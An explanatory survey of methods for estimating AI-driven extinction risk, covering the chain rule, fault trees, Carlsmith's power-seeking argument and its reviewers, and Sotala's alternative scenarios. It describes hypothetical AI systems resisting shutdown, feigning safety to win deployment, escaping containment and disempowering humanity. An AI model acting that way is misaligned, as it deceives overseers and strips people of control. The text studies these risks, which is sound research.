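# How scenario analysis of AI-driven human extinction splits the question into parts

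## What scenario analysis of AI-driven extinction is, and why it relies on reasoning

Scenario analysis of AI-driven human extinction is a way of studying whether and how artificial intelligence could cause the death of every human. No one has data on such an event, so researchers divide the question into smaller ones: which routes could lead to extinction, what would have to happen at each step, and which steps have supporting evidence. Much of the technique comes from safety engineering, where analysts in the 1970s had to estimate the risk of reactor accidents that had never happened.

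An analysis has five steps:

1. Fix the endpoint, which is the outcome whose possibility or probability the analyst wants to judge.
2. List the routes, the causal paths that run from some starting event to the endpoint. A scenario describes one route.
3. Cut each route into links, single steps that someone can call true or false, or give a probability.
4. Judge each link on the assumption that all the earlier links on its route have already happened.
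5. Mark the links that have no evidence.

The statement "AI could wipe us out" combines at least four claims: that someone builds a system with certain abilities, that people fail to stop what the system does or what others do with it, that the harm reaches people everywhere, and that nobody survives. A person might have good evidence for the first claim and none for the last. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) split the question because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. Some analysts start with the premises of a single argument, while others start with a diagram of many routes, the possible means of killing, or the things that keep people alive.

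### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that public debate tends to conflate. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation, although people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future and every realistic way to regain it, though people could still be numerous and materially well off. "Loss of control" is the usual name for the event that causes disempowerment.

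The wider term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Much writing about existential risk is therefore about futures in which people survive, and a probability of existential catastrophe is not a probability of extinction. The endpoints can overlap, and each can happen without another happening first. For example, humanity might be disempowered by handing decisions to machines over many years, without any disaster.

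Extinction means that no humans are left alive, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. One that left a population unable to reproduce would not count until the last person died, and an argument that infertility would lead to extinction has to state its assumptions about biology and the technology still available. An analyst must also set a time limit, because surviving this century and surviving indefinitely are different claims with different probabilities.

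A catastrophe can cause severe harm without causing extinction. A financial collapse, a regional war or a worldwide communications failure would leave people alive in many places, some of whom depend little on the systems that failed. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of proposed causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) says that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the whole range of environments in which humans live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond would also have to fail. He cites an estimate that epidemics after European contact killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, and a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills over five billion people. An argument for extinction would have to explain how the remaining three billion or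 so die too. Other modellers expect a much milder outcome from nuclear war, but even given the higher figure, he judges such a war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the path from an AI hazard to an existential outcome as a sequence. A hazardous process involving AI has real-world effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, preservation and recovery fail, and the existential outcome occurs. They treat the sequence as an illustration, since stages can merge or drop out, and elsewhere they describe it as a series of failing barriers. Each transition needs its own argument. An AI system's exceptional score on a reasoning test is evidence about the start of the sequence at most. Research on badly specified objectives can establish that a type of failure exists, but not how probable extinction is.

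### Why frequencies are not available

For common accidents, risk analysis is mostly counting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) uses car accidents as an example. Americans had about 15 million of them in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, which makes 50,000 deaths. In a population of 200 million, that is a yearly risk of 2.5 in 10,000 per person. The figure works as a forecast as long as conditions stay similar from year to year.

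Nobody could compile such a count for human extinction. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic claims cannot be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once". They also describe a selection effect called the anthropic shadow. If any past event had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so survivors find no extinction in their past however high the risk once was. The problem extends beyond AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* starts from the fact that the most severe catastrophes of any kind have never occurred.

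ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly probability of extinction from causes unrelated to human activity below one in 870,000. That bound covers risks such as asteroids and volcanoes but not AI, because almost all of the survival record predates computers.

Many of the proposed scenarios for AI-driven extinction, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, depend on capabilities that no one has yet demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise. Data on how often present systems fail describe different machines from those in the scenarios, with different permissions and different people supervising them. Forecasts can also change the outcome, because people who take a threat seriously may act to reduce it.

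### What takes the place of frequencies

Analysts fall back on physical limits, analogy, formal argument and expert judgement. These suit different links, and they vary a lot in quality.

Physical limits are the firmest of the four, because they can rule out whole classes of scenario. The reactor analysts could rule out a power plant exploding like an atom bomb, because only 3–5% of its fuel is the kind of uranium a weapon needs. They could also discard most of the accidents they could imagine, because a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt. Extinction research has similar but looser limits. To cause extinction, a natural pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise at extremely high rates, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work showing how one could be the primary cause.

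Analogy estimates a risk from similar events that happened or nearly happened. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by the risk modeller Gordon Woo to count near misses. If asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century will most likely pass without a strike, and an analyst who looks only at strikes will underestimate the risk. Counting close passes helps to correct the estimate. The weakness of analogy is that the choice of comparison can determine the result. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

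Formal argument means deriving a conclusion from stated assumptions. The best-known example in this field is the doomsday argument, which is based on where people now alive fall within the whole of human history. Estimates made with it range from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it ends within a century. Beard and colleagues rate this family of arguments very low for rigour, though they accept that it can provide a starting estimate to revise with evidence.

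A formal argument about a single link can be more useful. Sienicki and Sienicki examine the worry that an AI system with a slightly wrong objective might do something terrible. Suppose the system's scoring rule differs from what people want by at most ε for every action it could take. The rule can then overrate the chosen action by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε, so the system's choice is worse than the best by no more than 2ε. Anyone who argues from a small error to a disaster therefore has to show that the error becomes large somewhere, for instance among actions nobody tested, or that the measure of "what people want" leaves out something critical.

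Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, which are wide for AI. In 2020, before much of the detailed work on how AI could cause extinction existed, Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues found no method that was best overall, but they prefer expert elicitation to single opinions or plain averages. In this structured procedure, experts typically give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. They also note that averaging can produce inconsistent results. A group's median probability that superintelligence arrives, multiplied by its median probability of extinction if it does, can differ substantially from the group's own median probability of extinction by superintelligence.

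### The chain rule

An analyst who puts probabilities on the links of a route combines them with the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The terms with "given" are conditional probabilities. P(C given A and B) is the probability of C in a world where A and B have happened, which can differ greatly from the probability of C alone. The rule holds whether or not the links influence one another, as long as each probability takes the earlier links into account.

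The NRC study used coin flips to show why splitting a question into parts helps with events that nobody has seen. The probability of fifty heads in a row is 0.5 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. We can calculate this without seeing such a run because we know how a single flip behaves. Routes to extinction lack this advantage because several of their steps are as unfamiliar as the whole route.

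Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same rule at a coarser grain. With C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about and E for any of their three endpoints,

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and not C)

The first term separates the chance of a disaster from the chance that the disaster becomes permanent. The second covers outcomes without such a disaster, such as gradual disempowerment, and dropping it assumes that its probability is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula.

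### Gates, fault trees and event trees

Most endpoints can be reached by more than one route, so engineers draw diagrams with two kinds of junction. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all the events below it happen, while an OR gate needs at least one. If events A and B are independent, the probability at an AND gate is P(A) × P(B), and at an OR gate it is 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)), which is one minus the chance that neither happens.

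A fault tree starts from an unwanted event at the top and works backwards through logic gates to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree runs forwards from one initial failure and branches at every later point where a safeguard may work or fail.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the Reactor Safety Study the first large-scale application of both. NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault-tree tools by 1971, according to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The US Atomic Energy Commission then recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to apply them to power plants. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who met him in 1972, was persuaded but uneasy about attempting it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.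 About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States at the time, and none had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity.

Rasmussen's team first used only fault trees, but these were poorly suited to tracing how one safety system's failure affects the next, so they added event trees. A typical sequence starts with a broken coolant pipe. The core stays intact if emergency cooling works and melts if it doesn't. After a melt, the next branch covers the systems that trap radioactivity. To estimate the probability that emergency cooling fails, the team built a fault tree for that branch using failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves, and rates of human error. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year for 100 reactors.

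The NRC study acknowledges several limits that matter for AI. The team could not prove that they had listed every accident, though they thought a serious omission was unlikely. They were least sure of how they had handled common mode failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. They gave no probability for sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate one. This is a problem for applying the method to AI, since deliberate action by people or AI systems is central to many extinction routes.

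Critics attacked the study so harshly that the Commission disavowed its executive summary, and the study regained its standing only after a major reactor accident. Jackson and colleagues take it as a model but doubt that the classical method fits AI without heavy adaptation. The method assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a system can fail, whereas AI systems work in open-ended settings, make decisions opaquely and can fail in ways that hide the error. The reactor team could also check some of its system estimates against operating experience, and found that they matched closely, but extinction analysts have no comparable check on the final links in the chain to extinction.

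### A worked example

Suppose an analyst lists two routes to extinction, with probabilities invented here for illustration. On route 1, developers lose control of an AI system (0.5), the system then causes a worldwide catastrophe (0.2), and nobody survives it (0.1). On route 2, people use AI to cause a worldwide catastrophe (0.3), and nobody survives it (0.1). Each probability after the first on a route assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

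- Route 1: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%
- Route 2: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3%
- Either route, if independent: 1 − (0.99 × 0.97) = 0.0397, or 3.97%

Each route is a set of links under an AND gate, and an OR gate joins the two routes. If the routes are independent, adding their probabilities gives 4% but double-counts the 0.03% of cases in which the conditions for both hold. The total would be exactly 4% if the routes could never occur together, and 3% if route 1 occurred only when route 2 did too. Independence is doubtful, since survival on either route might depend on the same food stores and remote settlements.

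The calculation also indicates where better evidence would matter most. If new evidence halved the probability of the first link of route 1, the total would fall only to about 3.5%, whereas halving that of the last link of route 2 would lower it to about 2.5%. An omission can matter as much as either change. If the analyst had overlooked a third independent route with a probability of 2%, the correct total would be about 5.9%.

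## One argument cut into premises, with a probability on each

The chain rule applies to a single argument as well as to a set of routes, if each premise is treated as a link. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies it to the worry that people will build AI systems that take power away from them. Joe Carlsmith wrote the report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. Carlsmith's version is unusual in giving every premise a probability, and it ends in existential catastrophe rather than extinction.

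### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but doesn't qualify, because it models only the game.

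"Power" here means anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money, computing capacity or control of infrastructure. Carlsmith calls a system misaligned if it behaves in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives. He concentrates on power-seeking because other failures are easier to contain. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup, whereas an AI system has a reason to resist being switched off if its plans would go better if it kept running.

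These are the premises in plain words, each with his probability given the ones before it.

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total: 65%.
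5. This power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered almost all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Multiplying the probabilities in order gives 21% after premise 3 and 14% after premise 4. On these numbers, a trillion-dollar failure by 2070 is more than twice as likely as the catastrophe.

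Carlsmith treats the 5% as a rough estimate. When he gave all the premises low probabilities and then high ones, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit one of the premises, and he excludes people's deliberate misuse of AI. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it.

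In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His note on the revision gives no new values for the premises, so readers can't see which estimates he changed. Even certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%, so he must have raised a later premise or his allowance for scenarios outside the six. He later wrote *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, a condensed account for an Oxford University Press essay collection.

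### Why misaligned systems might be easier to build

Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering jobs. It could be false because aligned systems turn out to be easy to build, or because they are hard to build but the misaligned ones look so bad that nobody wants to deploy them.

Carlsmith's case for the difficulty starts from how machine learning works. Developers search through a huge number of possible systems for one that scores well on some measure of behaviour, which is usually only a proxy for what people care about. They don't choose the system's objectives directly, and they can't simply read them off afterwards. A system might score well because it pursues what the developers want, or because it pursues something else that happened to produce high scores in training. Developers will struggle to tell these cases apart if they don't understand how the system works, and it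 is even harder if the system benefits from looking safe.

For these reasons Carlsmith expects a fully aligned system, one that would not seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances, to be very hard to build. But premise 3 uses a weaker standard, under which the system has to avoid such behaviour only on the inputs it meets in use. Developers can work towards that by improving its objectives, limiting its abilities, or controlling its surroundings through monitoring and physical restrictions. He thinks that penalising visible power-seeking heavily during training might help a lot, and that fifty years is a long time to get better at it.

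Someone might deploy a misaligned system because it pretends to be safe. This requires a fairly specific combination of conditions, since the system must care about what happens after its current task, gain enough from deployment to make pretending worthwhile, and fool people who are watching for such deception. Even without being deceived, a company might overrate its ability to control a system because the system is so profitable, or knowingly accept the danger because most of the harm would fall on others. However, ordinary testing should expose many problems, and regulation, lawsuits and fear for their own safety give managers reasons to hold back.

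Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 is his judgement of how the considerations on each side balance. He reasoned about mechanisms and did not measure how often training produces a power-seeking system. He had no APS systems to measure, since he judged that the systems of 2021 lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both.

### From costly failures to permanent disempowerment

Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so the damage in premise 4 is roughly six times that. Carlsmith cites an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 in the United States alone. A society can lose sums like these and still govern itself, so premise 5 needs a separate argument.

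His reasons for doubting the premise come mostly from history. Serious failures by weaker systems could act as warning shots, prompting recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans before anything irreversible happened. People also sometimes turn down technologies that the incentives seem to favor. Nuclear accidents contributed to large cutbacks in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Nuclear weapons spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. People have largely refrained from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons.

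The reasons for believing it are about strategy:

- If AI systems take over much of AI research, their abilities could grow faster than governments and companies can learn from accidents.
- If safe systems cost more or perform worse, careful developers fall behind. These include people who want to use well-behaved AI to defend against the other kind.
- A misaligned system with long-term objectives might behave well for years after deployment, until events shift the odds in its favour. People would then get few warnings to learn from.

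In a middle outcome, people can't remove the misaligned systems but keep some power. Premise 5 would then be false, though Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would be stable, because the systems would still have reasons to increase their power.

Premise 5 has weaker support than premise 3. Researchers can study the training process behind premise 3 in existing systems, though these are less capable than the ones in the argument, whereas premise 5 concerns how the whole world would respond to an unprecedented event. The historical analogies are of limited use because a reactor doesn't adapt to countermeasures. Carlsmith gives premise 5 a probability of 40%, reasoning that total disempowerment is far more extreme than a trillion-dollar failure, but that a world that had let such failures happen would already be in serious trouble.

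### What the reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to put their own probabilities on the premises. In the form it sent them, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it said it wanted only a loose sense of their views and preferred even rough numbers to words like "plausible". Twelve of the reviews are public. Their overall probabilities range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The median is a little under 3% and the mean is about 17%.

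The table shows ten reviewers' answers. It omits Soares, who regrouped the premises, and an anonymous computer scientist, some of whose answers are ambiguous.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Median reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 10% | 65% | 90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 80% |
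| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 10% | 64% | 95% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 57% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 98% |

The reviewers differed most on premises 3 and 5, where the highest answer is hundreds of times the lowest, almost entirely because of Thorstad. Without him, the highest answer on each of those premises is about five times the lowest, and the widest relative gaps are on premises 1 and 4, where the highest is at least nine times the lowest. The remaining reviewers all put premise 2 between 50% and 90%.

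Multiplying the median probabilities for each premise gives almost 10%, but the median of the ten reviewers' own totals is under 3%. Most reviewers were pessimistic about several premises but optimistic about at least one, and a single low probability is enough to make the product low. Beard and colleagues warned that this kind of inconsistency can arise when groups average their answers.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report's reasoning but called its 5% estimate "much too low". He expects governments and companies to respond so badly that they would fail at alignment even if it were not especially hard. He also thinks few systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage and still weak enough for people to stop, so premise 5 would follow quickly from premise 4. He put 85% on premise 1, 95% on a version of premise 3, and 95%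 on catastrophe given those two.

Some reviewers didn't accept the product as their final answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave probabilities that multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. Like Soares, he worried that long chains of premises tend to produce totals that are too low.

### What the premises reveal about a disagreement

Splitting the argument is most useful because it shows where two people disagree, sometimes even when their totals match. David Wallace, a philosopher, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems by 2070 unlikely (10%), but trillion-dollar failures very likely if the earlier premises held (95%). The engineer put 90% on the systems and 10% on the failures. If they had reported only their totals, they would have seemed to agree, even though almost any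 news about AI would make their estimates diverge.

The method also helps when totals are far apart. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, reached 0.5%, while the product of Kokotajlo's answers is more than 80 times as high. They were close on incentives, at 80% and 90%. The largest gap was at premise 5, where Aschenbrenner said 20% and Kokotajlo 95%, and the next largest was over the date in premise 1. Aschenbrenner thought that people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI abilities grew explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism depended on warning shots, and he saw many ways that suitable ones might never come. Discussing that question would be more useful to them than comparing 0.5% with 65%.

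Carlsmith gives another defence of splitting in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. He accepts that multiplying premises can introduce errors, but points out that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. As a partial check, he also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. The check is weak, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to his original six numbers.

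Forecasts made in 2026 matter most directly for premise 1. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to be alive then. His 65% drew on the forecasts available in 2021, which varied widely. In one model, the probability of transformative AI by 2070 was above 65%, while median answers in a 2017 expert survey ranged from 3% to over 50% for dates around 2066, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who in 2026 expects APS systems well before 2070, or thinks they already exist, should put premise 1 close to 100%. If nothing else changes, Carlsmith's total then rises from 5.1% to 7.9%, Wallace's from 2% to about 17%, and the engineer's from 2.3% to 2.5%. Thorstad's is still only about one in three million.

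In practice, changing the first probability would also change the later ones, because they depend on it. Earlier arrival of APS systems would leave less of the fifty years that made Carlsmith more hopeful about alignment, and more years before 2070 in which failures could happen and grow. Today's systems would also more closely resemble the dangerous ones, so experiments on them would be better evidence. Wallace suspected that nobody could build APS systems without learning to understand AI goals. If such systems arrived early and developers still didn't understand their goals, he would have to raise his 30% for premise 3 as well.

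### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gives 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5. He accepts that more power would help almost any agent achieve its goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will seek power. For example, commanding an army would help a toddler get more sweets, but toddlers don't try to take command of one. To reach disempowerment, Carlsmith needs to show that AI systems would try to take power from all of humanity, and Thorstad thinks the report offers too little positive argument for this. He also doubts that any disempowerment would be permanent.

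Other researchers have tried to support the claim by proving theorems about how often agents with varied goals would prefer options that give them power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish the version of the claim that the argument from power-seeking depends on.

Carlsmith can grant that benefiting from power is different from pursuing it. A sensible agent weighs the downsides of an attempt and the chance that it fails, and Carlsmith already assumes this when he describes systems that behave well until the odds change. He also doesn't claim that a takeover attempt is certain. If APS systems are possible and people have strong incentives to build them, his middle three probabilities imply about a 90% chance that the systems don't disempower humanity.

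The objection also bears on premises 3 and 4 more than on premise 5. The probability on premise 5 is conditional on AI systems having already sought power in unintended ways and caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, so doubting again that they would seek power at all would count the same doubt twice. The remaining questions are whether they would aim for control over everyone and whether people could stop them. Even Aschenbrenner, who thought stopping them would be fairly easy, put 20% on this premise. An answer of 0.5% requires great confidence that people would correct the systems or that the systems' aims would be limited, and it needs an argument as much as Carlsmith's 40% does.

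Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises the quality of the support. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about premise 6, and his case for premise 5 relies on loose analogies and strategic guesswork. He also shares some of the scepticism, since the whole story strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. That is a reason to start from a low probability. But weak arguments for a premise don't justify being 99.9% sure that it is false, which is what a probability of 0.1% on premise 3 means.

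### From single numbers to distributions

A single figure such as 40% doesn't show how unsure its author is. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates tried to include that uncertainty in the calculation. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote the essay for a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that wanted its views on AI risk tested.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online communities with a strong interest in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately orders an AI to destroy humanity. Bates also assumed in the calculation that the relevant AI gets built.

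The simulation ran 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer to each question at random, usually from a different person for each question, and multiplying the answers together. Bates borrowed the procedure from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it in 2018 to explain why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations even though standard estimates suggest there should be many.

Ignoring the uncertainty, Bates calculated a risk of 18.7% from the survey. In the simulation, about half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, and the essay's main claim is that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world.

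A smaller case shows how the mean and the median come apart. Suppose that a group is split on two premises, with half the answers to each at 90% and half at 10%. The average answer is 50% for both, and 0.5 × 0.5 gives 25%. If we draw the answers at random instead, there are four equally likely results:

- 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%
- 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%
- 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%
- 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

The mean of the four is still 25%, but the median is 9%. One low answer makes the whole product low, because the other answers can't exceed 100% and so can't raise it. The gap between mean and median grows with the number of premises and the spread of the answers. Bates tested this by shifting each of Carlsmith's own probabilities by no more than 1%. The results clustered around the ordinary product, as expected with so little uncertainty.

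When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the simulation can't lower the mean. Bates reached 1.6% by summarising the runs with the geometric mean of the odds instead. To calculate it, one converts each run's probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n runs, and converts the result back to a probability. In the small example, this gives 12.5%.

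Readers of the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* argued about whether this was the right average. One commenter considered it a good default, with exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. That average is harder to justify for one person's uncertainty about which world they are in. Someone who thinks the four results above are equally likely to be the true risk should bet as if the risk were 25%, because that is how often the catastrophe would happen across many such cases. The median is still informative because it shows that most of the risk comes from a minority of bad cases, but it doesn't make the overall risk smaller.

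The simulation also treats each person's answers as unrelated, and Bates acknowledges that it breaks down if they are correlated. If the same people in the small example give the high answer to both premises, the results are 81% for half the group and 1% for the other half, with a mean of 41% instead of 25%. This appears to happen at least some of the time. Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave 75% or more to every premise, and drawing his answers separately would break up a consistent view of how AI development will go. Each run also combines opinions from people who chose to answer an online survey, rather than sampling possible worlds, so the results can't show how risky the world is unless those opinions are well founded.

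Bates's results are more useful as a guide to where more evidence would help. The self-described experts gave Carlsmith's premise 5, that people would fail to contain a power-seeking AI, a probability of about 75%, while the other respondents gave it about 50%. That premise accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals.

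## Many alternative routes: fault trees and taxonomies

Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out people who use AI to kill deliberately and wars that automated weapons escalate beyond what anyone wanted. Some researchers think that a single chain of steps like his misses most of the risk, because any one of many routes could lead to the same outcome.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the two views. A conjunctive model joins its conditions with an AND gate, so the disaster can't be more probable than the least likely condition. A disjunctive model uses an OR gate, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. The entry uses Carlsmith's argument as its example of a conjunctive model and a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, as its example of a disjunctive one. Both models are simplifications, since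 a real disaster can involve both kinds of gate.

Many small risks can add up to a large one. Ten independent routes with a probability of 3% each give a total of 26%, even though each looks unlikely on its own. But the routes have to be distinct. An AI system might escape by persuading a guard or by exploiting a software flaw, but an estimate of the chance of escape by any means already includes both, so listing them separately shouldn't raise it. Carlsmith's premises are broad enough to include many such variants, so a list of alternatives adds most when it contains routes that his premises exclude.

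Some analysts build the list of routes to extinction from published work and from experts. Others start with all possible cases and divide them with yes-or-no questions until every case belongs to a category.

### A tree built from the literature

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used the first approach to draw a fault tree. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, which they define as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself repeatedly, and the resulting "takeoff" produces a superintelligence. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world, and uses it to cause the catastrophe. The catastrophe could be extinction. Barrett and Baum don't define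 what else would count, except that humanity's loss of control would not count by itself.

Two branches meet at an AND gate below the top event. On one, a superintelligence gains the decisive advantage, which requires three conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, where containment means anything that keeps an AI from gaining the decisive advantage.

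On the other branch the superintelligence acts unsafely, which requires three more:

- People fail to make its goals safe.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

The catastrophe requires all six conditions at the top of the tree, just as Carlsmith's argument requires all its premises, but there are alternatives lower down. A seed AI might have a new design, copy a whole human brain or be something else, and subdividing these options gives seven ways to create one. Takeoff could be fast or slow, and either could come from more hardware, better hardware or better software, which makes six ways. The superintelligence might escape containment or never have been contained. Together these give 7 × 6 × 2 = 84 combinations, before considering the system's goals.

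This count assumes an AND gate between takeoff and the failure to contain the result. Barrett and Baum connect the two with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next, but only "and" fits their definition of containment, because a superintelligence that people confine has no decisive advantage. If each of the two safeguards had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 25% of the time with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

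Barrett and Baum say they don't know which gate is right for another part of the tree. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: goals that end up safe, goals that stay the same as the system improves, openness to correction during takeoff, and any other measures. One of these might be enough, or an AI might need all four, so they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. If one success is enough, the chance that the measures fail as a group is about 6%. If all four must succeed, it is about 94%. Better estimates for the individual measures wouldn't settle which figure is closer. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. Equal weights would put the chance of group failure in this example at 50%.

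They also marked where people could intervene, borrowing from influence diagrams, which show how a decision affects later events. Boards that review risky research could stop some seed AI projects, and might be better at overseeing large dedicated projects than an AI that emerges from existing networks. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with a slow takeoff, but not a fast one. Restrictions built into the AI, or other AIs that police it, might prevent an escape. Research on safe goals affects 30 points in the tree, because there are three approaches to goal safety and each can fail in five ways, either before or during takeoff.

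Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because rigorous estimates would have required much more research. But someone proposing a safety measure can still use the tree to see which routes the measure affects and which it leaves open.

### Alternatives to the standard story

Barrett and Baum's scenario is close to the one that Kaj Sotala thought had dominated the discussion, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In his book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he looked for alternatives at every stage. Sotala (2018) explains in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that he did this because people who concentrate on one scenario may miss others, and because critics are right that a story with many specific details is unlikely to come true in exactly that form.

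He starts with superintelligence. An AI that is good enough at one dangerous skill, such as cyberwarfare or manipulating people, can do great damage without being better than people at everything. How good it has to be depends on the world's defences. Human-level intelligence is enough in some positions, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

Instead of the AI escaping, its creators might release it to keep up with competitors, to commit crimes, because they think it deserves freedom, because they trust it, or because they are desperate. It could also stay officially confined and still be in charge. Sotala imagines a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by rejecting its advice.

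In his third alternative, the AI acts before it is sure to win, whereas in the standard story it waits. If there are several AIs, one that waits might lose to another, so it could make sense to act early even with a poor chance of success. An early attempt might fail to conquer the world and still kill hundreds of millions of people. Sotala calls the ability to do this kind of harm a "major strategic advantage", and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths. The turmoil after such a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make a later, worse failure more likely.

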